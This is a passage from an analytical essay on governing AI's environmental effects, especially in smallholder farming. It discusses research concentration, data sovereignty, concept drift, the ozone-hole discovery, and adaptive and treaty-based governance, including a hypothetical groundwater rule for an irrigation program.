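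The report is slightly inconsistent about what openness achieves. Its recommendations favour open data and code partly to build trust, but in an earlier chapter Galaz and his co-authors warn that transparency does not automatically lead to greater trust or better decisions. The warning seems right. Farmers who learned about the 40 kg error would rightly trust the program less, but they might have no other source of advice. Openness makes errors easier to find, but someone still needs the power to correct them. *Seeing without knowing* lists ten limitations of transparency and concludes that it is inadequate for governing algorithms.

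### Where the companies and the research are

Audits can protect smallholders from a bad product but cannot give them a say in which products exist. The 1,114 companies that Galaz and colleagues found in the investor database Crunchbase in 2021 give some idea of who has that say. The group's map of these companies and the investments in them shows that funding differed notably between regions and followed the "digital divide", the gap in access to digital technology between rich and poor. The map doesn't show where farmers use the products, and an investor database may well omit a farmers' cooperative that builds its own tools.

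Research is similarly concentrated. For the 2025 report, Galaz and colleagues counted how often each country appeared in their 8,504 studies, including as the first or second author's place of work. The United States appeared 2,548 times and China 2,286, compared with 438 for Italy, 429 for Australia and 386 for Brazil. The Maldives appeared twice and Tuvalu not at all, although both are low-lying island states especially vulnerable to rising seas. Niger, whose population could grow from 26 million in 2024 to 56 million by 2054, did not appear either. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, one of the report's key insights is that current AI research on climate and sustainability does not focus on the most vulnerable regions and communities.

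These counts combine the places that researchers study with the places where they work, so an American team's study of Kenya would add to both countries' totals. They also do not adjust for a country's population or total research output. Tuvalu has only about ten thousand people, so its absence is much less surprising than Niger's. If Rayyan wrongly rejected less-cited articles from poorer countries, the true gap could be somewhat smaller, but only an enormous error could explain a difference between thousands and zero.

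### Measures for inclusion

In the 2025 report, Galaz and colleagues ask researchers to prioritise collaboration in low- and middle-income countries and to develop methods that work with little data. They say governments should pay for good data from regions that lack it, share powerful computers, and help local communities get independent advice on AI. Philanthropies, they say, should make computing power and reliable tools available to researchers and organisations with few resources. They also want AI to support local knowledge instead of replacing it. This may be difficult, because farmers develop much of that knowledge over generations and, according to the 2021 paper, data-driven methods do not easily capture it.

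The report also cites principles of Indigenous data sovereignty as an example of responsible practice. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples control the collection and use of data about themselves and their lands. This can conflict with the report's call for open training data. A map of where a community fishes or gathers medicinal plants could improve a conservation model, but it could also guide outsiders to those places. The report asks public agencies to share data "where appropriate" but does not specify who decides, and data sovereignty requires that the community be able to refuse.

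Groups working on the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, often go further. IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South* (2026) observes that people in advanced economies increasingly make decisions about AI, while communities in the Global South are often hit hardest by the social and ecological consequences. Venturini and Meira (2026), in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, add that a few companies and countries have shaped both the technology and its rules. A regional position paper for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, published by Globethics (2026), therefore asks for computing infrastructure and independent audit capacity within the region, and for training and retaining local talent. This would partly settle who audits, since the region would not have to rely on foreign auditors.

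The Transnational Institute's *Who governs the algorithms of the green transition?* warns that local ownership does not prevent national elites from capturing public infrastructure, and asks who can audit, challenge and change that infrastructure.

Galaz and colleagues argued in 2021 that even equal access to the technology would not guarantee fair results. Even if every farmer in a district got the same software and saved money with it, equipment suppliers, which increasingly operate as data companies, could use the information they gather to lock farmers into unfavourable contracts or charge some of them more. Farm workers, especially migrants, could also lose their jobs to automation. Similar problems may affect small-scale fishing and coastal communities, where fishing employs some 37 million people, and small forestry businesses, which employ another 41 million. A programme would overlook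 these problems if it counted only how many smallholders had received the software.

### Who is in the room

The 2025 report lists only European and North American institutions for its authors. Affiliations don't show where people come from or what they know, but the pattern matches the one that the report criticises. It also affected the findings, because only the authors rated the research areas, with 15 to 23 of them rating each one, partly on how easily NGOs and local communities could use its AI tools. They advise caution about the results and ask that future assessments involve more people from low- and middle-income countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania. The 2021 paper did slightly better, with two co-authors at an agricultural data programme in Cali, Colombia. The complaint that an elite had written the Biosphere Code is therefore almost as strong ten years later.

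Hausmann, Toivonen and Cortés-Capano (2026) argue in *A reflexive artificial intelligence governance for transformative change in sustainability* that transparency, explainability and participation easily become technical add-ons when they leave the distribution of power unchanged. For example, an organisation can invite marginalised people to a meeting after it has decided to use AI. More diverse authors would not be enough for Hausmann and colleagues, because they also want communities to help decide whether to use AI at all. They want restricting it, withdrawing it or never adopting it to count as legitimate outcomes.

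The 2025 report's recommendations do not include such a right of refusal. Such a right would give smallholders a stronger position than any audit, because they could reject even an accurate program if they disliked its purpose or its owner. It would also be difficult to put into practice, because someone would have to decide whose refusal counts. Farmers in one village may disagree with each other, and if those upstream refused a program that reduced fertiliser run-off, people downstream would still be exposed to the pollution.

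## Governing AI before its environmental harms are certain

An audit can show that a program damages a lake only after the damage has begun, and some lakes never recover. Galaz and his co-authors therefore want governance to start while the evidence is incomplete. In a Taipei Times opinion article, Galaz gave the example of social media, which seemed clearly beneficial at first. By the time people noticed the widespread misinformation there, it was already making the COVID-19 pandemic and climate change harder to manage.

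Waiting also makes correction harder. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for "planet-centered" AI, draws partly on the 2021 paper on systemic risks to argue that early design choices and incentives can entrench a technology's behaviour even after the harm becomes evident. For example, a farmer who has bought machines that work with only one program cannot easily switch. But a rule made early may block a useful program that would never have done any harm. The strength of the evidence therefore matters, and it varies a good deal between the harms that Galaz and colleagues describe.

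### Failures that spread between farms

In digital farming, sensors send readings from a field to distant computers, since few farms have enough computing power of their own. Software there turns the readings into instructions, which machines in the field may carry out at once. A fault in shared software could therefore spread beyond the farms to the mills and shops they supply.

Galaz and colleagues use the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", failures that arise from interactions within a complex system even when people manage each part properly. Attackers can also exploit the connections between these parts. In June 2021, ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until someone pays, forced many US meat plants to shut down.

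The shutdown shows that a digital failure can stop food production at many sites at once. But outside attackers caused it, and Galaz and colleagues do not report that any AI failed or any ecosystem suffered. They have no example of a farming program that failed by itself and set off a regional food shortage, so they infer this risk from other complex systems. They also point out that connected systems can absorb shocks well. Indigenous farming systems in Bali, for instance, solve problems in a decentralised way and are very resilient, and some researchers have proposed using AI to support such systems.

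### Efficiency and the loss of diversity

The other main mechanism is slower. A landowner uses AI to get the highest possible yield of one crop, an approach that pays best on large, uniform fields. Other crops and wild species disappear, including some that pollinate plants, eat pests or break down dead matter. Harvests may stay high for years despite these losses. But when a drought or a new pest arrives, few species are left to compensate, and the ecosystem may go through a regime shift.

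Ecological research supports most of these steps, including the claim that less diverse ecosystems are more vulnerable to shocks. AI's role is the least supported step, since Galaz and colleagues write only that AI "could accelerate" the loss.

The group also accepts that efficiency is not dangerous in itself and may be desirable in engineered systems such as traffic. Galaz's opinion article complicates this distinction with a traffic example, in which a flash flood can bring a city with one huge freeway to a standstill, while a city with many routes copes better. The danger seems to depend on whether an improvement removes spare capacity. Fixing a leaking irrigation pipe saves water without reducing resilience, but persuading a whole district to plant the same variety of wheat makes it easier for one disease to ruin the harvest.

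### Models trained on a past climate

A model can also become wrong without anyone changing it, because the patterns it learned no longer hold. Computer scientists call this "concept drift". For example, a program that learned from thirty years of records that a pest arrives in May might advise farmers to spray too late when warmer winters bring it in April.

*Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the 2021 paper, warned that models built on historical ecological conditions "could fail". The published version says such models "are likely to fail". Neither version reports a test of a farming or forestry model, so the stronger wording rests on the general theory of drift and on ecologists' knowledge of regime shifts. These support the mechanism reasonably well, but they don't show how often models fail or how badly.

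Developers can often correct gradual drift by retraining the model on recent data. A regime shift is harder to handle because there are no data from the new state until the ecosystem has entered it.

Galaz and colleagues describe many of the AI risks they identify as "tentative, and difficult to quantify with precision". They could not tell whether the risks are intrinsic to AI or arise because people put it to new uses faster than regulators can write rules. Faster rule-making might be enough if the problem is mostly speed, but the programs need a different design if the risks are intrinsic.

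### Designing for surprises

The Biosphere Code, as Next Nature published it, sets out such a design. Algorithms should be open to reprogramming and able to adjust their own behaviour. They should alert society to unexpected results rather than "fail quietly". They should also encourage resilience, which the contributors link to diversity (different crops or programs), redundancy (backups) and modularity (separable parts, so that a failure stays local).

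A simple calculation shows how diversity and modularity help. Suppose that 1,000 farms use one program with a 1% chance of a disastrous fault each year. Now suppose instead that they use ten separate programs, with 100 farms on each and the same 1% chance of a fault:

- The expected number of farms affected is 10 a year in both cases.
- The chance that at least one program fails rises from 1% to about 9.6%.
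- The chance that at least half of the farms fail in the same year falls from 1% to about one in 40 million.

Diversity therefore means more small failures but far fewer disasters. This is usually better for a region's food supply, because neighbours can make up for 100 bad harvests but not for 1,000. However, the calculation assumes the programs fail independently. If all ten rely on the same weather forecast or cloud provider, much of the benefit disappears.

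The other design principles also have drawbacks. A remote connection that lets an engineer repair every irrigation pump in an emergency could also let an attacker shut them all down. An algorithm that adjusts its own behaviour is harder to check, so it would need to keep a record of every change.

### The ozone hole example

The Code's contributors used the hole in the ozone layer as their example of a quiet failure. They wrote that algorithms had discarded very low satellite readings as outliers, which delayed the world's response by a decade. But two NASA scientists, Bhartia and McPeters (2018), explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that NASA kept the readings. The algorithm relied on 21 standard ozone profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of ozone, and it flagged readings far outside this range as unreliable.

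Processing ran about nine months late, so the team did not see the satellite readings from October 1983 until June 1984. It noticed the low values within hours and analysed them within days. The team then compared the readings with data from a ground station at the South Pole, which showed about twice as much ozone. The station's data were wrong, presumably because of an operator's error. New data from the station confirmed the satellite readings in October 1984, and the team submitted a conference abstract that December. In May 1985, before the conference, British scientists published their own discovery of the ozone loss, based on measurements from another Antarctic station.

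Bhartia was on the NASA team, so he has a reason to defend it. Joseph Farman, who led the British group, recalled in an interview that NASA had flagged about 70% of that October's data and that nobody was looking at it. But the abstract predates the British paper by five months, which supports NASA's version. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, blames poor communication between isolated groups more than overconfidence in algorithms. The British group wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm their low readings, but the letter went to a centre that did not manage the satellite instruments.

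The Code is therefore wrong that the algorithm caused a ten-year delay. The history still supports a version of its principle, because the algorithm did raise an alarm, but people also needed a reliable second measurement and a way to reach whoever could interpret it. The Code is only partly right to credit diversity and redundancy with the discovery, since one independent station found the ozone hole but another delayed NASA.

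### Adaptive rules and weak institutions

In the 2021 paper, Galaz and colleagues suggest "hybrid and highly adaptive" governance, in which governments and private bodies combine mandatory rules with self-regulation. The rules would have to change as the climate, ecosystems and AI change. For example, a law could require an emergency stop in every irrigation program, while an industry body updated the technical tests each year. Galaz and colleagues want this governance to be polycentric, with many centres of decision, but they leave how to build it to future research.

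This approach resembles "anticipatory governance", or preparing for a technology's possible harms before they are certain. The OECD's *Steering AI's future* (2025) uses that term for proactive strategies and applies a five-part framework to AI. The term does not appear in the 2021 paper by Galaz and colleagues or in the Code, so here it is only a label for their ideas. They come closest to it in the earlier version of the paper, where they remark that people could act "proactively" on foreseeable risks.

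Existing environmental law can apply to decisions made by AI. A limit on nitrogen in a river, for example, applies whether a farmer or a program chose the dose. But such laws could make special AI rules unnecessary only if somebody enforces them, and Galaz and colleagues did not take enforcement for granted.

The UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 fits this pessimism. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *COP31* (2026), the talks ran two days late and ended without an overarching agreement. Cibele Queiroz, a centre researcher who attended, thought it was right to reject the proposed text, which did not mention fossil fuels and was not based on science. A larger worry was a predicted fall of about 70% in climate finance pledges, which could also leave poorer countries with less money to monitor their ecosystems.

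The summit's failure counts against any plan that needs a quick global agreement. But the summit did not test AI rules, and its failure is no evidence about whether a regional water agency can enforce a limit. The centre concludes that negotiations remain essential but that coalitions and other initiatives must move faster alongside them, which is close to polycentric governance.

### A binding convention

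The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment and the Japanese company Hitachi propose a more centralised system in *Artificial Intelligence and Sustainability Transitions* (Fornabaio, Saloum and colleagues, 2026). Governments would spend two years building shared scientific knowledge about AI and the next two negotiating temporary limits on the riskiest research. In years four to six, they would adopt a framework convention with binding core duties, which each country could implement in its own way. AI models, data and software would need certification to cross borders. The precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, which uses trade measures to reinforce compliance.

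The convention would give countries a common minimum standard, which polycentric governance cannot guarantee. Without one, a developer could move to wherever the rules are weakest. But Fornabaio and colleagues themselves consider a global treaty unlikely in the short term, and Antalya gives little reason for more optimism. Trade controls would also be harder to enforce than they were for ozone-depleting chemicals, because customs officers can inspect gas cylinders but cannot check every download.

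The proposal also deals mainly with highly capable AI that could escape human control. A simple irrigation program could help drain an aquifer without coming near any limit on computing power. Local and national rules would therefore still have to cover most of the harms that concern Galaz, even if governments adopted the convention on schedule.

### Who would be accountable

If many bodies write the rules and keep revising them, each can blame the others when something goes wrong. Machen and Pearce (2025), in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, find a similar problem where governments use AI to make climate policy. They argue that when AI becomes part of everyday decisions, responsibility is scattered and there is no end date. A formal state of emergency, by contrast, gives a known authority extra powers for a limited time.

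Machen and Pearce also fear that AI will narrow the options before the public can debate them, and favour people who build models over those with other kinds of knowledge. Even good forecasts can cause harm. Some systems predict water conflicts a year ahead, which marks certain places as trouble spots and can draw attention away from whoever caused the shortage. These are serious concerns for anticipatory governance, because agencies that must watch ecosystems constantly will probably use AI to do it. Machen and Pearce would allow AI as one source of knowledge among many, subject to debate by experts and the public, with room for values that are hard to quantify.

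Galaz's texts offer a partial reply. The 2021 paper includes mandatory rules among its measures, so its flexible approach is not entirely voluntary. Galaz later called for legal measures too, through the Beijer Institute. Asked about ethical considerations in the McGill Reporter's *Ensuring AI plays a positive role in climate action*, he preferred to call them "governance or regulatory challenges". But none of these texts establishes who is accountable when a company, an industry body and a government agency have each approved part of a system that fails. Many bodies can share governance and still be accountable, provided the law makes one of them responsible for each decision.

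### What an adaptive rule would need

An adaptive rule needs something to measure, a level that triggers action, and a body that must act and has the power to change or stop the system. The following hypothetical rule would govern a program that controls irrigation across a farming district.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The average groundwater level in 20 wells, which the regional water agency measures every month |
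| Threshold | More than 30 cm below the program's forecast for two months in a row, or below a fixed minimum at any time |
| Responsible body | The water agency, which must publish a decision within 14 days |
| Power | The agency can order the developer to correct the program, or suspend it and put farms on a fixed water ration |

The agency measures the wells itself because the company has an interest in good results. Comparing the water level with the forecast can reveal concept drift while there is still plenty of water. The fixed minimum is also needed because a program's forecasts could be accurate even as it empties the aquifer. Since a regime shift may come without warning, the minimum should leave a wide margin, and the agency should also track how much of the district grows a single crop.

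Fornabaio and colleagues recommend two tools that resemble parts of this rule. One is the circuit breaker, which pauses trading in a financial market when prices move too fast. Irrigation needs a gentler version, such as the fixed ration, because crops could die if the agency switched the program off during a heatwave. The other is a set of indicators based on the planetary boundaries. These would be too coarse here, because one district's program would not visibly change a global measure.

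To address Machen and Pearce's concerns, a suspension could expire after 60 days unless the agency held a public hearing and renewed it. Farmers and people downstream should also help choose the indicator, because groundwater levels would not show whether a wetland had lost its birds. The agency would need to revise the thresholds as the climate changed, but developers and large farms would have an incentive to lobby for looser ones. The law could let the agency tighten a threshold immediately, but require it to publish its evidence and wait a season before loosening one.
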